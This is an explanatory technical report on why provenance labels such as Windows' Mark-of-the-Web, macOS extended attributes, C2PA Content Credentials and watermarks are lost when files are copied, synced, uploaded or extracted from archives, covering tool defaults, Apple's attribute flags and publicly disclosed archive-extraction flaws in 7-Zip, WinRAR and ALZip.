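# Why provenance labels are lost when files and data move between tools

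## What provenance labels are and where they are stored

A provenance label is a record of where a piece of digital content came from or how someone made it. The record may be attached to the content or stored separately. Examples include the note that Windows adds to a downloaded file, the camera model and date inside a photograph, the signed editing history that some cameras and AI image generators attach to their pictures, and the invisible pattern that an AI company embeds in its model's output. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA, 2025), which sets the standard for those signed histories, defines provenance as "the facts about the history of a piece of digital content".

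Operating systems use these labels to decide when to warn a user about a file, and newsrooms use them to trace where a picture came from. But most labels are optional, so a program can copy, convert or upload a file as designed and still lose the label, and the new file will look normal. In this report, a "transfer" is any step in which a tool reads content and writes a new copy, whether or not the content changes.

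### One download, three labels

Firefox labels the files it downloads, using a different method on each operating system. *Downloads*, a page of Mozilla's developer documentation for the browser, describes these methods. On Windows, Firefox writes an alternate data stream, which is an extra named run of bytes that the NTFS file system keeps with a file. This stream, named Zone.Identifier and known as the Mark-of-the-Web, holds a zone number (3, for the internet), the file's address and the address of the page that led to it. Windows then shows an "unblock" checkbox in the file's properties, and the SmartScreen filter and Office's protected view also use the label.

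On macOS, Firefox stores the same two addresses in an extended attribute, a named piece of data that the file system keeps beside the file's contents. The Finder shows them under "Where from". Firefox also adds the quarantine data that macOS uses for its own checks. On Linux, Firefox records only the source address, under the name download-uri, and Mozilla lists no security check that depends on it. Firefox writes no label on any of the three systems when a file is downloaded from a private window.

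On Linux, Firefox passes the label to GIO, the file-handling library of the GNOME desktop, and GIO's companion service GVFS stores it in a database separate from the downloaded file. According to Red Hat's *Using GVFS Metadata*, GVFS keeps this data private, so it is available only on that machine. The Arch Linux manual page gives the user's data directory as the location of the database files. A colleague who receives a copy of the download on a USB stick therefore does not receive the label.

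The developer who built the database explained in *Data about Data* (2009) why it was used instead of extended attributes. Listing 10,000 files with one attribute each took 8.3 seconds with extended attributes, against 1.4 seconds with the new database. Only a user with write permission could set extended attributes, everyone who shared the file would see them, and FAT, the most common file system on removable drives, did not support them. Commenters objected that commands such as cp and mv would separate a file from its notes, since only copies and moves made through GIO update the database. The timings are old, but developers still have to choose between labels that depend on the file system and labels that depend on the software.

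Other Linux programs label files differently. According to curl's *--xattr*, the download tool curl can also record a file's source address, but it does so only when the user asks, and it stores the address in an extended attribute named xdg.origin.url. A program that checks only for curl's label will miss Firefox's, and vice versa.

### Four places to keep a label

Labels stored beside the file's contents include extended attributes and alternate data streams. Linux man-pages' *xattr(7)* describes extended attributes as name-value pairs. The class open to ordinary programs can hold anything from a file's character encoding to a web address, though a stream can hold more. Microsoft's *File Streams (Local File Systems)* explains that on NTFS even a file's main contents are an unnamed stream, and that a colon separates the file's name from the name of any further stream. The Mark-of-the-Web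 on report.pdf is therefore stored at report.pdf:Zone.Identifier. This kind of storage works for every type of file, including plain text, because adding the label doesn't change the contents.

A label stored inside a file is part of its bytes, so an ordinary copy of the file includes it. Photographs have long carried embedded metadata, such as the camera, date, photographer and caption, in formats such as Exif, IPTC and XMP. Nobody signs these fields, so anyone can edit them. Content Credentials, which follow the C2PA standard, add a digital signature. Each record, called a manifest, contains statements about how the content was made and a hard binding, which is a cryptographic hash that ties the manifest to the exact bytes of one file. Embedding a label requires a file format with a place to store it. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) notes that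 signed metadata for text works only in structured documents such as PDF and Office files.

A watermark sits in the content itself. An encoder slightly changes the pixels or sound, and a decoder later reads the pattern back. Visible watermarks, such as a logo in the corner, also exist, but they are easy to remove and fake. An invisible watermark can hold only a little information. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports message sizes of 16 to 256 bits for image watermarks, and 256 bits is only 32 characters of plain text. That is enough to mark the content as AI-made or to store an identification number, but not to store an editing history.

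The last place is a record separate from the file, such as the GVFS database. AI services keep logs of which account made a request and which version of the model answered. For formats that cannot hold a manifest, C2PA recommends that publishers keep manifests in a repository outside the files. Fingerprint registries are also separate records. A fingerprint is a short code that a program computes from how content looks or sounds, so that similar copies give the same or nearly the same code. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint adds nothing to the content. The registry stores the code, and a checker computes it again from the copy being checked.

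When a provenance record is stored separately from the file, there must be a way to match a copy of the file to its entry. GVFS uses the file's location, a fingerprint registry uses the content's appearance, and a watermark can supply an identification number. These systems often combine two storage places, with a small mark in the picture that identifies a longer record in a database.

### What a tool does in a transfer

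To copy a file, a program opens the source, reads the parts its programmers wrote it to read, and writes them to a new file, leaving out anything else stored with the original.

According to Microsoft's documentation, the current version of Windows' built-in copy function preserves a file's extended attributes and alternate data streams, but not its security settings. A programmer may instead write a loop that reads blocks of bytes from one file and writes them to another. Microsoft's *How can I perform a CopyFile, but also flush the file buffers* (2022) warns that this loses all three. The two copies would have identical main contents, but only the one made with the built-in function would still have its Mark-of-the-Web.

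*Portable Network Graphics (PNG) Specification (Third Edition)* (Adler, Boutell and colleagues, 2025), the standard for a common image format, defines three sorts of program. A decoder turns a file into an image, an encoder turns an image into a file, and an editor modifies an existing file while preserving the additional information in it wherever possible. The program in which most people crop a photo is not an editor in this sense, because it decodes the file to a grid of pixels, changes the grid and encodes a new file from the result. The new file lacks any information the program did not set aside while reading the old one. An older edition, *PNG (Portable Network Graphics) Specification, Version 1.2*, noted that ordinary image editors "usually discard all unrecognized information while reading in an image", and urged programmers to do better.

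A label stored inside a file or alongside it therefore survives a transfer only if the tool copies it, the new file's format has a place for it, and the destination can store it.

### Four causes of loss

1. The destination cannot store the label. Microsoft's *File Systems* cautions that copying a file from NTFS to a FAT drive loses its data streams, and no setting in the copying program can change that. Size limits can have the same effect. On the Linux file system ext4, all of a file's extended attributes together must fit in one block, at most 4,096 bytes. File formats are destinations as well: a picture's manifest has nowhere to go in a format without a slot for it.

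2. The tool was not told to copy the label. The simple read-and-write loop is the standard case. Sometimes the choice falls to the user, as in the Windows file manager Directory Opus, where GPSoftware's *Copy Attributes* describes one setting for comments and tags held in a stream and a further one for all other streams. Here both ends could have stored the label, and a different tool or option would have kept it.

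3. The content changed, so the label no longer fits. Any change to the bytes that a hard binding covers invalidates the manifest, even if the tool carefully copies the manifest across. C2PA designed it that way, because a signature that still validated over altered pixels would be worthless.

4. Someone removed the label on purpose. A photographer may delete the location from a picture for privacy. Young and colleagues describe less innocent motives: using a picture without restrictions, or making its origin uncertain.

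The PNG format's own rules can lead to the loss of a provenance label. A PNG file consists of blocks called chunks, each with a four-letter name. Under the original specification from W3C, the web's standards consortium, a lowercase fourth letter means that a program that does not recognise the chunk can safely copy it into a modified file, while a capital means that it cannot. Content Credentials use a chunk named caBX. According to C2PA Tools' *Technical Information*, an unofficial guide, the capital X means that software should remove the chunk if the image changes. An editor with no knowledge of C2PA is therefore following the rules if it drops the manifest after a crop. However, W3C's *Safe to copy bit clarity*, a discussion paper for the specification's Third Edition, called the meaning of the letter "currently contested".

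When a file has no provenance label, it can be hard to tell why from the file alone. Some social media sites drop metadata on upload, and the resulting file does not show whether the company chose to delete the metadata or used image software that never copied it. Other files never had a label, such as a download from a private Firefox window or a picture from an AI model run without its watermarking component. In this respect, they look the same as files that lost their labels along the way.

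### Surviving, resisting forgery, being readable

People often call a label "robust" or "secure" without saying which of three separate properties they mean.

Whether a provenance label survives a transfer depends as much on the route as on the label. Jia and colleagues define a signal's durability as the probability that a checker can still read it after the transformations content typically undergoes on a route, given that the checker could read it before. A durability of 0.9 means that the signal remains readable after nine in ten of those transformations. If a file makes five transfers, and each independently keeps the label with probability 0.9, the label arrives with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The same label can also survive far more often on one route than on another. Jia and colleagues report that a detector still found one image watermark, VINE-R, in 99.8% of pictures after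 an AI model had regenerated them, but in only 36.3% after a model had turned them into video.

A way of storing labels resists forgery if an outsider cannot attach a false label or alter a true one unnoticed. The extended attributes that ordinary Linux programs use do not resist forgery, because anyone with permission to write to the file can change them. Signed manifests resist it only partly. An attacker cannot alter the statements without breaking the signature, but can strip the manifest and sign a new one under another name. A valid signature shows who made the statements but not whether they are true, so the reader still has to decide whether to trust the signer.

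A label is readable by others if anyone with the file can find and interpret it. Content Credentials do well by this measure because the standard is open and checking a signature requires no secret. With watermarks, the more widely a company shares its decoder, the more chances an attacker has to work out how to forge or remove the mark. Many companies therefore keep their decoders private, so one service may be unable to read another's marks.

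| Where the label is | Survives transfers | Resists forgery | Readable by others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beside the file (extended attributes, alternate data streams) | Weak: tool and destination must both support it | Weak | On the same machine, by programs that know the name |
| Inside the file, unsigned (Exif, IPTC, XMP) | Good in plain copies, weak in re-encoding and uploads | Weak | Good |
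| Inside the file, signed (Content Credentials) | Good in plain copies, weak in re-encoding and uploads | Strong | Good |
| In the content (watermarks) | Good, though heavy editing can destroy them | Moderate: fails if the method leaks | Only with the right decoder |
| In a separate record (databases, logs, fingerprint registries) | The record is safe, but the link to the copy may break | Depends on who controls the record | Only with access to it |

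No row is strong in every column. Young and colleagues similarly find that signed provenance resists forgery but not removal by platforms, while watermarks resist removal but not forgery. They rate fingerprints as resistant to forgery, which seems generous, since they also describe how an attacker can adjust one picture until its fingerprint matches another's. They favour combining methods, with a watermark carrying an identification number that is used to look up a signed manifest in a database. They work at Microsoft, which co-founded C2PA and so has a stake in that answer, but their reasoning is sound because the watermark survives the uploads that strip the manifest, and the manifest supplies the signature that the watermark lacks. Someone still has to run the database and let others search it.

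## Copying, saving and syncing files

Extended attributes can disappear during routine tasks, such as duplicating a file, saving an edit or moving a folder to a USB stick. For example, if someone downloads report.pdf on Linux with curl and asks it to record the source address, curl stores the address in an attribute called user.xdg.origin.url. The "user" prefix marks the class of attributes open to ordinary programs. A copy of the report may or may not keep this attribute, depending on the command and options used to make the copy.

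### Linux: each command has its own default

ArchWiki's *Extended attributes*, a page in the Arch Linux community's documentation, lists what the common commands do.

| Command | What it does | Keeps extended attributes by default? | Option that keeps them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| cp | Copies files | No | --preserve=xattr, --preserve=all or --archive |
| mv | Moves or renames files | Yes, if the destination supports them | None needed |
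| tar | Bundles files into an archive | No | --xattrs, both when creating and when extracting |
| rsync | Copies and synchronises folders | No | -X or --xattrs |
| cpio | Bundles files (an older tool) | No | None listed |
| gzip | Compresses a single file | No | None listed |

Although the p in cp -p stands for "preserve", the option preserves only a file's permissions, ownership and timestamps, according to the GNU manual for cp, so a source address stored in an extended attribute is lost. The reason is partly historical. In 2019 Conrad Meyer, a developer of the FreeBSD operating system, pointed out that FreeBSD's cp is much older than extended attributes, and that the POSIX standard for Unix commands doesn't mention them in its description of cp.

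When mv moves a file within one file system, it only changes the file's directory entry, so the file keeps its extended attributes. To move a file between file systems, mv copies it and then deletes the original. If the new file system can't store extended attributes, they are lost without a message. jf (2013) reported this to GNU in *mv should not silently lose file extended attributes*, after moving files to a network drive, and argued that mv should refuse such a move by default. A GNU contributor changed the report's severity from "normal" to "wishlist", and ArchWiki still documents the same behaviour. If mv did refuse, a move to a USB stick would fail because of any extended attribute, even an attribute that nobody needs.

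With tar, the user has to request extended attributes both when creating an archive and when extracting it. According to GNU's *Extended File Attributes*, a page of the tar manual, the --xattrs option stores every attribute during creation but restores only those in the "user" class during extraction. Attributes in the other classes often concern security, and a different system might reject or misinterpret them. A source address is in the "user" class, so using --xattrs for both steps is enough to keep it.

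Saving a file in a text editor can also lose its attributes. Many editors save by writing a new file and renaming it over the old one, which protects the user's work if the computer crashes during the save. The new file starts without the old one's attributes, so correcting a typo in a downloaded text file can erase the record of where it came from. ArchWiki recommends configuring the editor to empty the existing file and write into it instead, but this removes the protection against crashes.

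Defaults also vary between builds of the same command. Komarov (2020), in *coreutils*, reported that the cp in the Guix distribution had been compiled without support for extended attributes. A user's report in GNU's bug tracker (2021) describes a GNU mv built for the Mac that dropped attributes when moving files between volumes, although Apple's own mv kept them. Holwerda (2026), in *Ubuntu 26.10 completes transition to Rust-based coreutils*, reported that Ubuntu 26.10 has replaced the GNU versions of cp and mv with new ones written in Rust. The GNU manual may therefore not describe every detail of what Ubuntu users now run.

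### macOS: the purpose of the copy decides

Apple took a different approach in 2013, mainly for its cloud storage service, iCloud. A program that copies a file passes macOS the reason for the copy, which Apple calls an intent, and a system function returns whether to keep each attribute. *XATTR_NAME_WITH_FLAGS(3)*, Apple's manual page for these functions, defines five intents: copy, save, share, sync and backup.

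The answer depends on flags, which are letters added to the attribute's name after a # sign. The attribute com.apple.lastuseddate#PS, for example, has the flags P and S. The Eclectic Light Company's *Which extended attributes does macOS Tahoe preserve?*, an article on a website about Macs, lists six flags for macOS 26 (Tahoe):

- C (content-dependent): the attribute describes the current contents, as a checksum does, so a program should create it afresh when the contents change.
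- P (no export): the attribute should not go to other people.
- N (never preserve): no copy of any kind should include it.
- S (syncable): sync services should include it.
- B (backup only): only backups should include it.
- X (saving only): only saves and backups should include it. Apple added this flag in macOS 15.

| Intent | Example | Attributes kept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copy | Duplicating a file with cp | All except those flagged N, B or X |
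| Save | Saving an edited document | All except those flagged C, N or B |
| Share | Attaching a file to an email | All except those flagged P, N, B or X |
| Sync | Sending a file to iCloud Drive | Only those flagged S and not N |
| Backup | Backing up with Time Machine | All except those flagged N |

The sync rule in this table comes from an older version of *xattr_flags.c*, Apple's source file for these rules. An Eclectic Light Company article words the rule more loosely, so that an attribute with neither N nor B would also be kept. But the article gives stripping attributes as the default for syncing, which fits Apple's code better.

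Most of Apple's own attributes have no flags in their names. For these, macOS looks up the flags in a table built into its code, which users cannot change. A developer can in theory cancel one of the table's flags by adding that flag's letter in lower case to the attribute's name, though this is very rare.

| Attribute | Treated as | Kept in |
| --- | --- | --- |
| com.apple.quarantine | PCS | Copy, sync, backup |
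| com.apple.ResourceFork and com.apple.FinderInfo | PCS | Copy, sync, backup |
| com.apple.TextEncoding | CS | Copy, share, sync, backup |
| com.apple.metadata: (download address, keywords, Finder tags and others) | PS | Copy, save, sync, backup |
| Five com.apple.metadata: attributes, mostly about sharing and ownership | B | Backup |
| com.apple.security. (a family of attributes) | S, or N in a sandboxed app | All five, or none |
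| com.apple.root.installed | PC | Copy, backup |

A sandboxed app is one that macOS confines to a limited set of files and services.

### The quarantine attribute under each intent

The attribute com.apple.quarantine holds a download's quarantine data. After macOS runs its security checks on the file, it changes a flag inside the attribute to record that the checks were run. The table lists the attribute as PCS.

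In a plain copy, the attribute stays. The duplicate contains the same bytes from the same source, so it deserves the same checks.

The C flag removes the attribute when a file is saved. Comments in Apple's *xattr_flags.h.auto* describe the choice as either applying the old attribute to the new file or generating a new one. A check on the old contents may not hold for the new ones, so starting again is reasonable. But the rule is blunt, because it treats a document with one changed word the same as one rewritten from scratch.

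When a user shares a file, the P flag causes the quarantine attribute to be removed. A comment beside the attribute's entry in Apple's *xattr_flags.c* reads "not public", because the attribute records how one user obtained the file, which is private to that user. If the recipient downloads the file with a browser that labels downloads, such as Firefox, the new copy gets its own quarantine attribute.

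The S flag keeps a file's label when the file syncs. Apple distinguishes sharing, which gives a file to other people, from syncing, which sends it to the same user's other storage. macOS should treat the file as cautiously on the user's second Mac as on the first, but no browser downloads the file there and adds a new label.

Backups keep the attribute because it has no N flag. A restored file should match the one that was lost.

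The table lists the download's source address, stored in com.apple.metadata:kMDItemWhereFroms, as PS. Without the C flag, the address survives a save, which makes sense because an edited report still came from the same website. But the P flag removes it when the file is shared, as it does the quarantine attribute. A colleague who receives the report by email therefore gets neither label, even if every program follows Apple's rules. People who receive a file from someone else are also the most likely to need to know where it came from. Apple's reason, given in its manual page, is that sensitive information should probably not go along with a shared file.

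### What iCloud Drive keeps in practice

Under the rules, both labels should survive syncing through iCloud Drive. In *Does iCloud Drive now lose almost all metadata?*, hoakley (2026), who writes The Eclectic Light Company's site, tested this in May 2026 with two Macs running macOS 26.4.1 and signed in to the same account. hoakley moved files with many attributes into iCloud Drive on one Mac and inspected them on both. On the second Mac, the files still had the quarantine attribute, Finder tags, the date of last use, the text encoding and hoakley's own attributes with an explicit S flag. They had lost all other com.apple.metadata: attributes, which would include the source address.

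The file on the first Mac still had all its labels, so someone who checks only the computer where they labelled the file will see no loss.

In a similar test in July 2023, iCloud Drive had still kept the com.apple.metadata: attributes unless they were too large, and hoakley found no relevant change to the published rules since then. In *Last Week on My Mac*, hoakley (2026) suggests either that Apple's engineers didn't know about the built-in table when they moved iCloud Drive to a newer framework, FileProvider, or that Apple decided to stop syncing these attributes. An accident of the move seems more likely than a policy, but Apple's documentation doesn't settle it. It states that the system decides which attributes to sync, that it syncs those with the S flag, and that "some older attributes are also synced", without naming them. The tests are also one version old, since The Eclectic Light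 Company was already covering macOS 27 by October 2026.

Adding #S to the name of a standard attribute does get the attribute through iCloud Drive. But the Finder and the Spotlight search tool then treat #S as part of the name and no longer recognise the attribute, so they can't use the label.

Apple's FileProvider also syncs at most about 32 KiB of attributes per item, and the system leaves some out if they exceed that total. In *From quarantine to provenance*, hoakley (2024) measured the limit for a single attribute at about 32,650 bytes. A web address is far smaller, but it shares the total limit with any attributes that other programs have attached to the file.

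Metadata stored inside a file, such as Exif fields, syncs through iCloud Drive along with the file's data, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *What gets synced in iCloud Drive?* (2026).

### Other destinations

FAT and exFAT drives cannot store extended attributes, so macOS writes them to a hidden companion file with the same name as the original, preceded by "._". Copies to these drives can keep their attributes this way, according to the Eclectic Light Company's *The secret life of the xattr*, but the label is lost if the two files are separated. The companion files look like clutter to anyone who doesn't know what they are. In *Copy from Mac SSD to NAS results in error*, a January 2026 thread on Apple's user forum, someone complains of a small extra file for every file copied to a network drive, and another user suggests removing them.

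Whether files keep their extended attributes on NFS, a common system for sharing files over a network, depends on the computer. According to ArchWiki, Linux has supported extended attributes over NFS since kernel version 5.9, but The Eclectic Light Company reports that files copied from a Mac to NFS lose all of theirs.

Cloud services other than Apple's mostly keep few attributes. According to hoakley, Dropbox appears to sync only a few types, and Microsoft's information about OneDrive is too vague to compare. Steve Harris, a developer who commented on hoakley's May test, explained that a company building on FileProvider has to use a settings file to list any additional attributes it wants to sync, so the result depends largely on what each company thought to include. Among the Linux tools ArchWiki covers, the syncing program Syncthing keeps attributes if the user turns on the syncXattrs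 setting, but rclone, which copies files to many cloud services, doesn't support them.

On a Mac, the backup rule keeps every attribute without an N flag, but it applies only when a program declares that it is making a backup. A script that runs cp every night gets the copy rule instead, and loses every attribute flagged B or X. On Linux, a script that calls tar or rsync without the extra option loses all attributes. ArchWiki suggests using the command getfattr to write the attributes of a whole folder to a text file. Any backup service can store that file, and the command setfattr can restore the attributes from it.

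A container image packages a program with the files it needs. Developers upload ("push") images to a shared server and download ("pull") them elsewhere. In *builder/dockerfile*, Snider proposed a change to the older build tool of Docker, a container program, so that builds would continue when attributes from another operating system couldn't be applied while unpacking an archive. A Docker maintainer reviewing the change warned that attributes might exist in an image on the developer's own machine but disappear after a push and pull. The maintainer recalled code that deliberately excluded most attributes for portability, but wasn't certain.

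### What the two designs get wrong

On Linux, the user decides with each command whether to keep a file's attributes. This design is predictable, since cp -a treats a source address like any other attribute. But users have to know about attributes they have probably never seen, and remember different options for cp, tar and rsync. The closest thing to a common rule is */etc/xattr.conf*, a short list of attributes that a shared copying library skips. The list mostly covers access permissions and the private data of particular file systems.

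Linux commands also process attributes without any information about what they mean, so they can keep one that has become false. ArchWiki's example attribute is a checksum called user.checksum. If a user follows ArchWiki's advice to set the text editor to write into the existing file, the old checksum stays attached after an edit but no longer matches the contents. Apple's C flag is designed to prevent this mismatch.

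In *cp (& friends) silent loss of extended attributes & file flags*, Apple engineer Kevin Elliott answers a user whose backup scripts had silently dropped attributes, and defends Apple's approach. He calls the idea that a tool can simply preserve extended attributes "dangerously naive", because different parts of the system give them different meanings and copying them blindly can do harm. Apple's copying tool ditto has an option described as preserving extended attributes, but Elliott explains that it has only ever kept the ones it recognises, which he considers the only safe choice. This is a good argument for security attributes, and the user's example was a protected system folder. It is weaker for a web address, which does no harm on another disk.

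Apple's design works only if every program follows the rules, and Apple has barely explained them. In *Extended file attributes stripped by iCloud sync*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer had waited more than two months for a reply to a bug report about lost attributes. The accepted answer was to add the S flag, with a link to The Eclectic Light Company for details. Apple's own tools don't always follow the rules either. A reader of hoakley's 2024 article added flags to the attributes that hold a script's digital signature, and Apple's codesign command then reported that the script had no signature. If iCloud Drive is ignoring the built-in table by accident, that is the same kind of error on a much larger scale.

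For preserving provenance, Linux's faults are easier to work around than macOS's. A Linux user who learns the right options can rely on them as long as the destination supports attributes. A Mac user can do everything correctly and still lose the source address because Apple changed how iCloud Drive works.

### How to notice a loss

Most of these losses produce no error message. The file opens normally, and its contents are unchanged, so their checksum matches the original. An error is more likely when the user asks for attributes by name. In Komarov's report, cp stopped with a message that it could not preserve them, but only because the command included --preserve=xattr.

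The reliable way to check whether attributes survived a transfer is to list them before and after and compare the two lists, preferably before deleting the originals. On Linux, getfattr --dump prints each attribute with its value, and adding --recursive covers a whole folder. For a tar archive, listing the contents with --xattrs and --verbose puts an asterisk beside each file that has attributes, and giving --verbose twice prints the attributes' names.

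*Extended attributes* (2017), from The Eclectic Light Company, recommends the Mac command `ls -la`, which shows an @ sign after the permissions of any file that has extended attributes. One attribute is enough to produce the sign, so a file that has lost its source address but kept a Finder tag still shows it. The command `xattr -l` lists the attributes' names and values, so running it before and after a transfer shows which were lost. For a file in iCloud Drive, the second list has to come from a different Mac, because the Mac that uploaded the file keeps its attributes whether or not they synced.

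## Downloading files and unpacking archives on Windows

When a Windows program drops a file's Mark-of-the-Web, the user loses information about the file's source, as with iCloud Drive, and may also lose a security warning, because Windows and Office check the mark before they open a file. Software makers therefore treat some lost marks as security flaws and publish fixes. Several of these flaws involve archives, such as ZIP files.

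### From the download to the warning

When someone downloads invoice.docx with a browser, the browser saves the document and writes a few lines of text to the file's Zone.Identifier stream. One line gives the ZoneId, a number for the kind of place the file came from. *Mark of the Web* (Stevens, 2025) lists five values: 0 for the user's own computer, 1 for the organisation's internal network, 2 for sites the user trusts, 3 for the internet in general and 4 for sites that could do harm. Two more lines, HostUrl and ReferrerUrl, give web addresses.

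In Stevens's example of an incognito download, the stream held the zone number but no addresses. Firefox does not mark files downloaded in a private window. Outlook also marks attachments when the user saves them to disk.

The mark takes effect when someone opens the file. Word opens a marked document in Protected View, a sandbox that limits what the document can do. When a user double-clicks a marked program in File Explorer, SmartScreen can check the program's reputation before it runs. A new, unsigned program with no reputation is likely to trigger a warning, even if the computer's other security software has found nothing wrong, according to *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Lets Malicious Files Evade Windows SmartScreen*, an article from the trade site Cyber Security News. Microsoft's HTML Help also uses the mark for help files, and Visual Studio uses it for programming projects (Faull,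 2022, *Propagate Mark of the Web from archives to extracted files*).

Lawrence, a developer who works on Microsoft's Defender security software, explains in *Mark-of-the-Web*, a guide for programmers, that Windows considers where a file is stored as well as its stream. A file on a network share doesn't count as local, even without a stream. A mark can lower the trust Windows gives a file based on its location, but can't raise it. A program that reads the stream directly, without asking Windows for the file's zone, can therefore get the wrong zone. Lawrence reports that Microsoft's own code for opening internet shortcuts had this flaw until a security update in February 2024.

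A user can also remove the mark with the "unblock" checkbox. Since at least 2023, Windows 11 has also deleted the stream from a program after checking its reputation at launch, whereas macOS keeps its quarantine attribute and changes a flag inside it. An unmarked program on Windows may therefore be a download that somebody has already run.

### What the mark depends on

A file downloaded on Windows is marked only if the program that downloads it writes the mark or asks Windows to write it. Browsers do this reliably for ordinary downloads. In tests of phishing defences reported by Cyber Security News in 2026, analysts at Attackd found that Chrome, Edge, Brave and Firefox all marked their downloads, including files that arrived through the special addresses web pages use for data already in the browser.

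Other ways of saving a file are easier for programmers to overlook. Lawrence describes a mail client that marked an attachment when the user chose "Save" but not when the user dragged it to the desktop. Browser makers had marked downloads for decades, but had to add marking again when websites gained a new way to write files to the user's disk.

Command-line tools and scripts often don't add the Mark of the Web to the files they download. The copy of curl that comes with Windows 11 doesn't add it, and neither does a script that calls Windows' networking functions directly. Those functions only fetch data, so the script's author has to know about the mark and add it separately. An AI agent that downloads files with the same tools will also leave them unmarked.

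The disk must also be able to store the stream. Stevens notes that a file keeps its mark when a user copies it to another NTFS disk, but loses the mark if the user copies it to a FAT-formatted USB stick and then back to an NTFS disk.

An organisation's policy can also prevent marking. Windows has a setting that tells programs not to save zone information, and administrators can apply it to individual users. Firefox checks this setting before it writes a mark. When some users asked for a way to turn marking off in Firefox alone, one of its developers refused, writing, "We won't actively support users shooting their foot." One of these users considered the streams clutter after finding them on hundreds of downloaded files.

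### Why archives are harder

A downloaded ZIP file has one mark, on the ZIP itself. The documents and programs inside are compressed data within the ZIP's main contents and have no streams of their own. When the user extracts them, the archive program decompresses each item and writes a new file, which Windows treats like any other file created by a local program. To preserve the label, the archive program has to read the mark on the archive and write it to every file it extracts, which is called propagation.

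Lawrence warns that an archive program must write the mark before it makes an extracted file read-only, because Windows does not allow the stream to be added afterwards. Another program could also open the new file in the short interval before it is marked. Windows' own ZIP extractor reduces this risk by first extracting the file to a temporary folder with a random name, then putting it in its normal location only after marking it.

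Extracted files also can't inherit a mark unless the browser marked the archive. In December 2013, emk reported in *Firefox 26+ does not mark downloaded non-executables as coming from Internet zone* that Firefox still marked programs but no longer marked ZIP files. Paolo Amadini, another developer, replied that this was deliberate. He said that extracting and running a program already took several steps, and he expected marks on harmless files to cause annoying warnings.

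emk, whose name is Masatoshi Kimura, pointed out that Windows can open a ZIP file like a folder, so a user could start a program inside an unmarked ZIP without seeing any warning. Marking the ZIP wouldn't produce a warning when the user opened the ZIP, only when the user opened a program inside it. Another participant compared two browsers on Windows 7. With Chrome, both the ZIP and the program that Windows extracted from it had marks, but with Firefox neither did. Amadini repeated his own tests on a clean system and found that he had been wrong about the warnings. Firefox 29 went back to marking every type of file.

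### WinRAR copies only part of the mark

Since version 7.10, the archive program WinRAR has by default copied the zone number, but not the addresses, to the files it extracts. Stevens (2025) tested this in *WinRAR MoTW Propagation Privacy* by extracting a program from a downloaded ZIP file. The ZIP file's mark held the zone number and both addresses, but the extracted program's mark held only the zone number.

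RARLAB's changelog, *Latest changes in WinRAR*, gives privacy as the reason for keeping only the zone value. The addresses can help identify a file's source, but they may reveal something private if the user passes the file on. Users can keep every field by turning off the "Zone value only" setting.

The shortened mark works as well as the full one for security, since Windows can still detect that the file came from the internet, but it is much worse for tracing the file's origin because it no longer identifies the website. Apple's rules also remove download addresses for privacy, but only when a program declares that the user is sharing the file. WinRAR removes them during extraction, even from files that never leave the computer. The downloaded archive keeps its full mark, so keeping the archive preserves the address in case it is needed later.

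WinRAR users can also choose which types of file receive the mark. When users limited the mark to certain file types, some links (entries that point to other files) did not receive it, though they did under the "For all files" setting. RARLAB fixed this in a test release of version 7.30 after Muhammad Awais reported it.

### 7-Zip: from refusal to an optional setting

The free archive program 7-Zip took longer to start copying the mark to extracted files. In a March 2016 request, *Zone Identifiers of unzipped files*, donnie B. (2016) asked its developer, Igor Pavlov, to add this feature because Windows' own extraction tool already had it. Pavlov replied that the overhead of an additional stream for each file was "not good in some cases".

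An archive can contain thousands of files, so labeling each one does add work. But Pavlov gave no measurements, and Windows' own extractor was already doing that work. In the Firefox discussion, Kimura had argued that writing the zone number should be fast, and that the slow part of Windows' marking process was the accompanying malware scan. He was discussing single downloads, though, and an archive program would have to write the zone number for every file.

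Pavlov also objected that 7-Zip did mark some files. If a user double-clicked a file inside an open archive, 7-Zip extracted it to a temporary folder, marked it and opened it. Lawrence joined the discussion and confirmed this for version 15.14, though not for version 9.2. Files that users extracted in the normal way still had no mark.

Joseph Musser agreed that 7-Zip shouldn't silently discard the warning, but he didn't want it applied to every extracted file, because he would then have to unblock them one at a time. He suggested a single warning before extraction, which would have avoided repeated warnings but left no record on the files for anyone who opened them later. In 2019 another user reported that version 19.0 still didn't mark extracted files, and that his organisation relied on the mark to protect its workstations from downloaded programs.

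In May 2022 Faull submitted a patch that would have made 7-Zip propagate the mark in every extraction, noting that Windows Explorer and WinRAR already did this. A month later, Pavlov released version 22.00 with propagation as an option. Stevens (2022), in *7-Zip & MoW*, found that the option was off by default. Users could turn it on for all files or only for Office files, which 7-Zip recognised by their filename extensions. The Office setting preserves the mark that Word uses for Protected View, but extracted programs still have no mark for SmartScreen to check.

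If a user opened an archive from within another archive, 7-Zip's file manager still didn't pass the mark on to files extracted from the inner one. *7-Zip Mark-of-the-Web Bypass Vulnerability on Windows platforms* (Coopersmith, 2025) records that a researcher at Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative reported the flaw in October 2024. Pavlov fixed it in version 24.09 that November, and the Zero Day Initiative published its advisory in January 2025. 7-Zip's changelog lists a fix in version 26.03, released in September 2026, for another loss of the mark during extraction.

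These fixes left the propagation setting at "No" by default. Attackd tested version 24.09 with that setting and a marked ZIP. The extracted program had no mark, so SmartScreen didn't check it when someone started it from Explorer. The changelog lists no change to this default up to version 26.03, and Releasebot's *7-Zip Release Notes*, a collection of copied release notes, shows none in the two versions from October 2026. Release notes can leave out small changes, but a developer would probably announce one that users had requested for a decade, so the setting is very likely still off by default.

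### Byeon's experiment: one file, two ways to open it

Byeon (2026), in *Trust Propagation Failure in the Recursive-Execution Path of Nested Archives*, tested whether the fixes for nested archives covered every way of opening a file. The experiment used 7-Zip 24.09 and ALZip 12.30, a similar program from ESTsoft, which had also released a fix. Both programs ran on Windows 11 with an NTFS disk.

The test file was a harmless calculator program in a ZIP file inside a second ZIP file. The outer ZIP had a mark with ZoneId 3. Byeon opened the inner ZIP in the archive program and launched the calculator in two ways. The first was to save it to the desktop with the "Extract" command and then launch it. The second was to double-click it inside the archive program, which wrote a copy to a temporary folder for Windows to run.

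The extracted copy kept the mark, while the temporary copy lost it. A checksum confirmed that the two copies had identical contents. ALZip gave the same result.

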